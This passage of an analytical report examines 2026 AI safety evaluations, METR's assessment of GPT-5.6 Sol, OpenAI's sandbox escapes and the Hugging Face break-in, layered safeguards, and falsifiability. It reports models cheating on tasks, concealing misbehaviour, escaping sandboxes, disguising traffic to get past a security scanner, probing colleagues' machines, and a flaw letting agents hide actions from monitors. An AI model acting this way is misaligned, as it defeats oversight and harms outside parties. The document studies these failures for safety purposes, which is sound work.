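METR named no capability result that would have reversed its judgment, but it did describe how its view of misalignment could change. Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were obvious enough for people to notice. This reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

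Evidence could, to some extent, count against this argument, because METR accepts that if visible misbehaviour is reassuring, its absence must be less so. But as Seth and Sankarapu pointed out, a model hiding its faults can leave the same record as a model without them. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't tell the two apart, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. So METR described what would worry it, but didn't describe any result from a test like this one that could remove the worry.

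### What METR has measured since June

METR has since tried measures that are harder to max out. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure METR considers very uncertain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so even the best model was cheaper than people only for small improvements. This measure has no perfect score, and evaluators can see how much an agent improved the result as well as whether it passed.

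On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic based on 11 weeks inside the company. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the study estimated that, on easily measured tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

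The study concerns a different company, but it weakens the June verdict's assumption of a steady trend. It probably doesn't overturn the verdict. Even if time horizons had doubled every 45 days from February, a leading model would have reached about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, by late June.

METR also changed its task suite in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks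 that take a person about a working week. If that is right, and the old and new suites measure roughly the same thing, the earlier and weaker Sol almost certainly did not have a horizon of 270 hours.

### Was the time-horizon test needed?

One argument that the test was needed is that it revealed the cheating. METR's staff found it by reviewing attempts at long tasks, and a tester who looked only at scores would have reported a very capable model. The cheating is also a reason to distrust other automated scores for Sol, including the ones OpenAI supplied.

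But cheating is a behavior, and evaluators could have found it by reading transcripts of any long tasks. OpenAI's own monitoring had found related incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. The cheating shows that the test was useful, but not that it was necessary.

METR's verdict rested on other benchmarks and the trend, which someone could cite to argue that the test was dispensable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a critic of the time-horizon chart, argues that such tests badly overstate what models do in real research. He calculates that agents inside OpenAI reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, roughly a thirty-third of the length the benchmarks imply, though this figure depends on his adjustments to OpenAI's data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports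 that in October its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These numbers support METR's verdict on Sol better than any of the three time horizons does.

This particular test does seem to have been dispensable. That doesn't show that METR could have managed without capability evaluations, because the other benchmarks were capability evaluations too, and earlier tests supplied much of the evidence for the trend. METR also judged Sol partly by its predecessors, which is least reliable when a model is suddenly much better than they were, as with Anthropic's expectations about Mythos Preview.

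### The four questions

METR published all three estimates, explained why they differed, and said that none was a robust measurement.

Because its test failed, METR relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the trend. The trend would still have been useful if the scores were wrong, as they could have been if Sol had underperformed on purpose. METR's argument did not include safeguards, because METR was judging what Sol could do and had no say over its release.

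The reasoning implies that benchmark scores far above those of other leading models would have changed the decision, but METR didn't say how far above. It could have set a threshold beforehand, such as a success rate on honest attempts at tasks that take several weeks, though it had no such tasks in June.

Later events have mostly supported the verdict on capability. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach High in self-improvement, the level below Critical. If OpenAI's ratings are right, the much weaker GPT-5.6 Sol was not Critical in June. METR's confidence that OpenAI would catch serious misbehaviour faced a harder test within weeks, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

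## OpenAI's July 2026 failures and its layers of protection

Before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn a model from its own staff because of behaviour its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what went wrong and how the company rebuilt its safeguards around defense in depth. Several protections are much better than one only if they don't fail for the same reasons, and the events of that summer and autumn give some evidence about whether OpenAI's protections do.

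### A model that kept trying

OpenAI built the model to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment that isolates a model from other systems, but this one often looked for a way out.

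In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records cite it.

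In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised what it was sending. It wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it did this to get past the scanner.

In the GitHub case, the model followed the wrong instructions, which an alignment evaluation might reveal. It also found a hole in its sandbox, which is the kind of ability that dangerous capability evaluations test for. The sandbox had seemed adequate because earlier models had given up on the submission when they found no way out.

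### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It built new evaluations from the failures, and found that better performance on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It added a monitor that reviews all of the model's work in a session instead of judging one action at a time, and can pause the session and alert the user. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

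OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it rated the action or the outcome. If it rated the outcome, a dangerous action that failed by luck would count as low severity.

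The replay is also limited evidence because OpenAI gives no rates and notes that the model might not repeat the same misbehaviour. Still, the limited release worked as intended, since the people watching it saw something their tests had missed and stopped it. OpenAI concluded that evaluations before deployment "remain essential" but miss behaviour that deployment reveals. It reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards since access had resumed several weeks earlier. That statement covered staff use of this model, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came out of a test.

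### Harm during an evaluation

OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, outlines the failures. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards during internal cybersecurity evaluations to test the full extent of the risk. The models got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

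Evaluators have a good reason to reduce safeguards during such a test, because a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about how well it could attack. Thorough elicitation therefore means removing refusals and supplying tools. But this also removes some of the protection, so the evaluators depend heavily on isolation when the model is most dangerous. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues warned that a test could do harm while it was running, giving the example of a worker who received deceptive messages. In the 2026 case, the test harmed a company's computer systems.

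This creates a circular problem for the position, because a developer needs the evaluation to find out how capable a model is but needs some idea of its capability to run the evaluation safely. Not For Private Gain (2026), which assesses how OpenAI has complied with the agreements behind its corporate restructuring, includes "how to test an unreleased model of unknown capability" among the decisions the company must answer for. Developers can partly avoid the problem by testing early versions of a model first and by isolating every new model as though it were very capable. Both measures add cost and delay, and strict isolation may also hide some of what the model could do.

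OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation in a lawsuit, but OpenAI's own figure also suggests that Hugging Face was not an isolated case.

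### The August and September pauses

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays.

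According to the August announcement, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Evaluations fell outside both categories, and OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

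The monitoring starts with small detectors that read the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This default is conservative, but the two steps together can take an hour, which is as long as the long-running model needed to find a way out of the sandbox.

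In September a research model again got out, using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, although OpenAI had by then removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause almost certainly began on 20 September, the date in OpenAI's own statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). That date also fits the 11-day pause in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, since training resumed on 1 October. Some wire reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, give 2 September instead.

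During the pause, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety documentation for frontier training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they advise developers to avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, keep records that nobody can alter, and use monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting levels at which such recognition blocks further work. Evaluation awareness would then be a reason to stop, rather than only a caveat in a report. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to deployment inside or outside the company.

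OpenAI also set teams of its most cyber-capable models to look for ways out of its research environments. The models found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and reported that the models had found no way out that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it.

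That finding covers containment and monitoring together. Agents did get out, but not both easily and undetected. Judging the two together is a reasonable way to apply defense in depth, since a containment failure is tolerable if monitoring catches it. But the word "trivially" leaves room for routes that take effort, and the long-running model had differed from its predecessors in its willingness to make an effort.

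On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the monitoring was sound when OpenAI relied on it to resume training.

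### Four layers at three stages

On 18 November OpenAI described four layers of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment makes a model less likely to attempt harmful or unauthorised actions, and sandboxing limits what it can reach if it tries. Blocking safeguards stop forbidden requests or actions, and monitoring detects trouble so that people or automatic systems can step in. How much each layer contributes depends on the stage.

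During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing. The models train in an "offline world" of saved web pages, where they get more practice at browsing and using applications than they would in a bare sandbox. According to the technology site IThome, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it can't rely on sandboxing alone, and it now surrounds the models with several barriers, including restricted permissions and network boundaries. It has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this doesn't shorten the time staff need to decide to give that order. The safety cases for training also require stronger evidence of alignment throughout the run, and they include the red-teaming with large amounts of computing power.

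Once employees start using a model, they may give it access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems. Sandboxing then protects much less, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, blocks built into its systems, and real-time monitoring. The main concerns are attempts to get around restrictions, data leaks, and messages sent to unauthorised destinations.

After a public release, OpenAI also has to deal with large-scale misuse. For GPT-6 Astra, the layers of protection at this stage included refusal training, abuse classifiers and a monitor. Sandboxing can do little for a model that customers connect to their own systems.

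The four layers are therefore never equally strong. Anyone multiplying their failure rates should first check how many of them provide much protection at the stage in question.

### The arithmetic of defense in depth

The case for using several layers is that their failure probabilities multiply, but this holds only if the failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which would be enough if it worked. If the ten techniques fail independently, they all fail together with probability 0.1^10, or once in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

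Real protections probably lie between these extremes. Suppose each layer still fails 10% of the time, but a fifth of those failures come from one shared cause that disables every layer. The shared cause then occurs 2% of the time, and each layer also fails for its own reasons 8% of the time. Two layers fail together about 2% + (8% × 8%), or 2.6%, of the time. Three layers still fail together about 2% + (8% × 8% × 8%), or 2.1%, of the time.

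| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | All failures independent | A fifth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 2.0% | 10% |

The second layer reduces the risk a lot, and the third reduces it a little. Further layers of the same kind add almost no protection, because the shared cause keeps the risk from falling below 2%. With three layers, halving each layer's own failure rate from 8% to 4% would barely change the risk, while halving the probability of the shared cause would cut it from 2.1% to about 1.1%. Dung and Mai therefore advise researchers to prefer techniques that fail under different conditions, often even over more reliable techniques that fail alongside the others.

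A theoretical analysis compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. One such condition is a sudden jump in capability, since a technique may work up to some level of ability and fail above it. Another is unwillingness to make the sacrifices that safety requires, which could lead a company to weaken all its protections at once. The analysis did not measure how often shared weaknesses cause several techniques to fail together.

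### A measurement of joint failure

Companies that let an AI agent use tools often check each action before it runs. Some checks are fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text, and others are language models that read the action and judge whether to allow it. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often such checks fail together. Yang ran a layer of 174 rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

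Two judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2% (29 actions). When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other missed it too about half the time. The rule layer missed 13.4%. If its errors were independent of the judges' errors, it and one of the judges would both have missed about 1.4% of the actions, and they actually both missed 1.3% (7 actions).

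Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. The two judges are equivalent to ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with one judge are equivalent to about 2.1. The rules presumably make different mistakes from the judge because they work by a different method and don't use any model's output.

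A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. By one way of counting misses, an extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any set of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, yet it caught two or three that each set of judges had missed. Developers often report each safeguard's success rate separately, so their reports may not show how much each one adds to the others.

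Some of the judges' shared errors may come from actions that are hard for anyone to classify. Yang could not separate this from a common weakness in the judges, and put the share due to difficulty between 31.8% and 61.8%. Changing whether sending an action to a human reviewer counts as a catch also reversed five of the study's conclusions.

The study's largest limitation is that nobody was trying to defeat the checks, whereas OpenAI's incidents involved agents that searched for gaps. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a dataset from outside the areas they covered, and the rule-and-judge pairs were much less independent on that dataset. The near-perfect independence on the combined data is therefore closer to a best case than to a prediction of real performance.

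OpenAI's statements about its autumn red-teaming include no comparable rate, but outsiders may soon be able to estimate one. In November, OpenAI gave four organisations "deep access". One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect it, ITPro reports. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Studying alignment and monitoring on the same run could show whether the two tend to fail together.

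### The measurement behind the other layers

An evaluation is arguably less a layer of protection than a measurement developers use to set the other layers, since it doesn't stop harmful actions itself as a sandbox or a classifier does. Missing a capability can therefore weaken several layers at once.

OpenAI's policy supports this, because its capability thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs. In August, doubt about Astra's cyber ability triggered both the extra monitoring and the strictest security controls. If the tests had understated that ability, at least the extra monitoring would not have started when it did.

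Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has three independent safeguards. Each fails 10% of the time if it is set for the model's true ability, and 40% of the time if it is set for a weaker model. If the tests are always right, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If the tests underestimate the model's ability one time in ten, all three fail together 0.73% of the time, and nearly nine in ten of those joint failures occur when the tests were wrong. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce the total to 0.27%. Better tests that underestimated the ability one time in a hundred would reduce it to 0.16% with only three safeguards.

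The long-running model also fits the claim, although no formal rating was involved. Because it kept trying when blocked, it got past a sandbox, got around a scanner and made approving actions one by one inadequate. All three protections had worked well enough with models that stopped when blocked. OpenAI's belief about what its models would do had gone out of date, which weakened several protections.

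The claim goes too far in two respects, though. First, some safeguards don't depend on test results. OpenAI now trains all its frontier models without live internet access, whatever their scores. If one of the three safeguards in the example always had the 10% failure rate, the total failure rate would fall from 0.73% to 0.25%, about the same reduction as adding a fourth safeguard. A developer must still decide which models count as frontier models, but that is much easier than judging whether a model has crossed a particular threshold.

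Monitoring also shows what a model can do. The people watching the long-running model discovered what the tests had missed, and OpenAI turned their observations into new tests. Evaluations are the other layers' main source of information before anyone uses the model, and monitoring can correct them afterwards if the misbehaviour is visible and the first instance isn't too harmful.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that an evaluation can weaken other layers of protection. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards to measure cyber abilities, and the remaining ones didn't hold. This kind of failure can therefore happen even when an evaluation doesn't miss a capability. A better test of the same kind would have needed the same reductions, and a stronger model would have been harder to contain.

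Dung and Mai leave safety evaluations out of their comparison, but call them promising elements of defense in depth because they differ so much from alignment techniques. This difference is good grounds for expecting evaluations to fail for different reasons than, say, refusal training. But the difference doesn't help much if the developer uses the evaluation to decide how much refusal training, monitoring and isolation to use.

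Altman and Brockman's proposal to require proof of adequate safeguards at each capability threshold would strengthen the link between evaluations and safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would give priority to whether people can still monitor the models. Shared thresholds would make it easier to hold rivals to the same standard. But if every company used the same measure and it missed a capability, all of them could have weak safeguards at the same time.

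### The four questions

OpenAI conceded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and it described failures that its own evaluations had missed. After the Hugging Face incident, it also conceded that sandboxing alone can't contain a capable model. OpenAI made these concessions after the failures, so they were more useful for its next decision than for the one that went wrong.

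In July, OpenAI relied on limited access and monitoring to make up for the tests' limits, and these did work when the tests were wrong. It now relies on the four layers. Removing live internet access from training should help even if an evaluation misses something, but safeguards that depend on a capability rating may not. Monitoring can make up for a bad test only if the model can't evade the monitoring, and METR and Redwood Research found at least one way agents could have evaded it.

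Three of the four stops followed a model's actions rather than a score: misbehaviour in use, the July attack and the September escape. The August measures also responded to preliminary evidence about Astra's abilities. OpenAI has stated in advance one condition for stopping, which is that staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. When it restarted in October, it reported what its red team had failed to find, but the public accounts don't name a result that would have kept training paused.

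OpenAI restored the long-running model before the attack in July, and it had already rebuilt much of its containment when another model got out on 20 September. The new safeguards may have helped, since the September model gained only limited access and OpenAI contained the incident. But the tests and layers of protection that OpenAI had judged sufficient for its research environment were not sufficient on either occasion, and in July the harm reached another company.

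## What the cases have in common, and whether the position can be proved wrong

The seven cases answer the four questions as follows.

| Case | What they conceded | What they relied on besides the tests | Which result would have changed the decision | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues | Six limitations, including models that behave well on purpose | Other ways of assessing risk, gradual release, dedication to safety | "Sufficiently concerning" results, with no figure | Tests harmed outsiders, as the paper had warned |
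| The calculation about tests with no failures | Harm rates are assumptions, and detection rates are hard to estimate | Evidence other than benchmarks for rare harms | A number of clean trials, calculated beforehand | Nobody has released a model on this basis |
| Inability safety cases | Named defeaters, and some steps without evidence | Reasoning, a margin of safety, monitoring | In the cyber template, a score at the apprentice level | No real release to check |
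| OpenAI's ratings | Scores are lower bounds, and covert underperformance would probably escape notice | The higher rating when in doubt, layered safeguards | Different scores would have changed the ratings, but OpenAI named none that would block a release | The models came out with conditions, and OpenAI held back a later one because of its behaviour |
| Anthropic's policy and risk reports | Quick biology tests can't show that the risk is low or that it is high | ASL-3 safeguards, monitoring, experience with earlier models | Not stated in detail | Claude hacked outside parties during tests |
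| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | None of its three estimates was robust | OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend | Scores far above those of other models, with no figure | Later ratings fit the verdict |
| OpenAI's layers of protection | No fixed set of tests anticipates every behaviour | Alignment, sandboxing, blocks and monitoring | A serious alarm that staff can't dismiss within 30 minutes | A second escape in September |

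Nobody in these cases claims that clean test results are enough to show that a powerful model is safe, and the reasons given have become more specific since 2023. Shevlane and colleagues could only warn that a model might deliberately behave well during tests. In 2026, OpenAI published the share of Astra's deliberate mistakes that its monitor caught.

They are much less specific about which result would change a decision. Kaur's formula and the cyber template are the most exact, but nobody has released a model using either one. OpenAI gives exact scores for some ratings, but no score that would keep a finished model off the market. Anthropic describes its threshold for novel weapons without naming a score.

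The cases also differ in how well the other measures would work if the tests were wrong. Anthropic's safeguards against known weapons would still work, and so would OpenAI's rule that frontier models train without live internet access. The reasoning in an inability case depends on the scores, so it would fail too. METR replaced a failed capability test mostly with other capability tests.

### Three claims in one

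The position combines three claims, and different evidence bears on each. The *insufficiency claim* is that dangerous capability evaluations can't establish by themselves that a model is safe. The *necessity claim* is that developers need these evaluations. The *adequacy claim* is that the evaluations and the other measures together are enough for a particular model in a particular setting. Someone can accept one claim and doubt another. Barnett and Thiergart, for example, accept that tests are insufficient but doubt that developers can compensate for this.

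The claim that evaluations are insufficient means that a dangerous model could pass its tests. One example would prove this, but no number of accurate tests could refute it, just as no number of white swans refutes the claim that some swans are black. GPT-4 Turbo comes close to being such an example. It scored 5% on buffer-overflow tests with poor elicitation and 100% with good elicitation, so the first result missed an ability, though not a dangerous one.

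A narrower version of the position can be refuted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. Because this claim is about the current state of the art, evaluators could refute it for one capability by showing that their procedure nearly always finds the ability in models known to have it, and continues to do so as new models appear. Such a refutation isn't far-fetched, since in Kaur's example of a sharp expert campaign, three failed campaigns would cut the odds of danger by a factor of 729. But Kaur's rates were illustrative, and a refutation would require measurements showing that a real campaign is that good.

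Whether the necessity claim can be proved wrong depends on how it is read. If it means that a model cannot be safe without evaluations, GPT-2 is already a counterexample, because it was harmless without any test. If it means that nobody can justifiably call a powerful model safe without evaluations, refuting it would take a sound argument for such a model's safety that doesn't rely on measuring what it can do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sketches an argument based on a system's design that might eventually qualify. A guardrail releases each of the system's predictions only if doing so raises the estimated risk by no more than a fixed amount. If that worked, a developer might not have to argue that the system was weak.

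The argument depends on conditions. For each deployment, the developer must check or assume a limit on the whole sequence of releases, because many releases that are acceptable one at a time could together become dangerous. Experiments can refute some of the conditions but can't certify them alone, so tests would still be useful as warnings, even for a system meant to be safe by design.

The usefulness reading is the easiest to check, since it would be false if developers made the same decisions whatever the tests showed. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI suspended its long-running model, stopped work in July and September, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its models' behavior, and it didn't need a new capability score for any of these decisions. But its August restrictions on the original Astra followed capability results.

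Events can refute the adequacy claim most plainly, as they did in July. OpenAI had judged its precautions sufficient for running cyber evaluations, but its agents broke into another company's systems.

For catastrophes, the same kind of refutation would come too late. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a release leads to catastrophe at 0.1%, and a critic puts it at 5%. A catastrophe would multiply the odds that the critic was right by 50. A release without one would multiply them by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95, so it would take 14 independent releases without a catastrophe to halve them. The adequacy claim is falsifiable, but a developer can't wait for a catastrophe to test it, so useful evidence has to come from smaller failures and from measurements of the protections themselves.

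Developers don't always supply such evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 0% on showing that its assurance processes were sufficient, because its framework mentioned no evidence of this. Barrett and colleagues were more careful in their exercise with the imaginary robot company. They noted that several properties are "jointly sufficient" only if they share no way of failing, and they listed this as an open defeater of their own case.

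### What Popper would object to

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to know what separates science from theories that only look scientific. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it easily without having seen the child. Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both men's actions by their feelings of inferiority. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that starlight would bend near the sun, and observations during an eclipse could have proved the theory wrong.

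Popper concluded that a good theory forbids things, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. The insufficiency claim forbids nothing about any particular model, so no incident can count as a success for it in the way that the eclipse did for Einstein's theory. The claim may still be true and useful, and Popper himself thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important.

Popper's more serious charge is that when a theory fails, its admirers can reinterpret it to fit the facts, which makes it harder to test. A developer would be doing this if it relied on the adequacy claim to release a model and then, after an accident, said that it had never called the tests sufficient. The reply would be true, but it would defend a different claim from the one that had failed.

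Evaluators can make the kind of risky prediction Popper admired. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its simulated company network, and GPT-6.2 Astra then did so in all 12 attempts. Because the institute had specified the event and the period, the forecast had clearly failed. A developer could make a similar forecast about its own release, for instance that no outside team will obtain a working attack of a specified kind within a specified number of hours.

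### Which assumption failed

Even a clear failure may not show which assumption was wrong. The French physicist Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that an experiment in physics never tests one hypothesis alone. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly, but in Duhem's view this showed only that something in Newton's system was wrong. The mistake might have been the idea of particles, or some other assumption about how matter acts on them.

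OpenAI's confidence in its July cyber evaluations seems to have rested on at least four assumptions: that the agents were no more capable than OpenAI believed, that the isolation had no flaw they could exploit, that they would not attack targets nobody had assigned, and that staff would notice any trouble in time. The break-in showed that at least one was false, but not how much each one contributed. People can disagree about such causes. When Claude hacked outside parties during tests, Anthropic's letter to Congress blamed the configuration of the tests rather than the model's goals, and a critic objected.

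Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer an illness from symptoms in the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each part. Evaluators are somewhere between the two. They can use a positive control to check their elicitation separately from the new model, a red team to check the sandbox, and replays of old incidents to check the monitor. Each check relies on its own assumptions, such as that the reference model resembles the new one. The assumption that a model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test is much harder to isolate.

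None of this means a developer can save whatever claim it likes. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's view does not imply that one can always rescue a hypothesis by adjusting something else. Duhem's examples suggest that a rescue requires giving something up. One hypothesis about polarized light could survive an apparently decisive experiment only if physicists abandoned a common assumption about what determines the light's intensity. Likewise, a developer who blames an escape on a faulty sandbox must expect repairing the sandbox to prevent more escapes, and events can show whether it does.

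### Revisions after July 2026

*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) also discusses the choice of which assumption to drop. Lakatos imagined radio astronomers whose measurements of a distant planetary system contradicted the accepted theory of gravity. Scientists could reject either that theory or the theory of radio optics behind the measurements. OpenAI faced this kind of choice with OPQA, its test of real research problems. After low scores on OPQA had helped to clear GPT-5.4, the company decided that the test was faulty and stopped using it.

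In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of revisions instead of a single one. He described a research programme as a hard core of ideas its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of other assumptions they adjust when something goes wrong. Every programme has failures it can't yet explain, but a progressive one also predicts new facts. Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate the return of a comet decades ahead. Supporters of a degenerating programme only invent explanations for facts already known, and Lakatos gave Marxism as his example.

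The position's hard core is roughly the claim that evaluations are necessary but not sufficient, and its belt contains the thresholds, sandboxes, monitors and policies. OpenAI changed much of the belt after July. It extended monitoring to evaluations with tools, which closed a gap that existed at the time of the attack on Hugging Face, and it removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models. Both changes were sensible, but they responded to a known failure. If they implied that no model would reach the internet from OpenAI's research environment, the September escape contradicted that.

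OpenAI's red-teaming in the autumn has a better claim to be progressive. If a sandbox alone can't hold a capable model, capable models that look for ways out should find some that nobody knew about. OpenAI had its models look, and they found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors. This was a new finding, not just an explanation of the July attack. It was still a much weaker success than Halley's prediction of an exact event.

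In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, adding conditions that faster progress must meet before it counts. The change looks defensive at first, but in November the company declared that it had met the threshold, partly because of what it expected from future models. That prediction will look wrong if Anthropic's progress doesn't speed up, though it would be easier to check if it came with a date.

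METR's new task suite, also from November, made it possible again for a strong model to fail, which had become unlikely on the old one. Its results also make the highest estimate for Sol, 270 hours, look implausible.

Most of the changes since July have been repairs after failures, though some have been discoveries. Lakatos would probably not reject the position on that record. He thought that new programmes may need decades to succeed, and that people can honestly stay with a degenerating one as long as its record is public. Such patience is more suitable for astronomy than for AI, where the failures have included break-ins at other organizations. He also insisted that there is "no refutation without a better theory", so a critic of the position has to say what should replace it.

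### The position as a policy

The best reply to the charge that the position can't be proved wrong is that it is advice, like "wear a helmet, but don't rely on it," rather than a hypothesis. Advice should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow other advice.

This reply doesn't cover the adequacy claim, because "these precautions are enough for this model" is a statement of fact, even if the policy behind it is sensible. Defenders of the position who give this reply also have to compare their policy with the alternatives, of which there are at least three.

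A developer could apply safeguards according to the computing power used in training, whatever the tests showed. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already use computing thresholds for other duties, set at 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on tests. But computing power doesn't show whether a model is better at biology or at hacking, and a small model can be dangerous too. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that a leading machine-learning conference demand stronger evidence for claims that powerful models are safe. Their rule would cover models based on either computing power or dangerous capability, so that nobody can avoid it by training a small but dangerous model.

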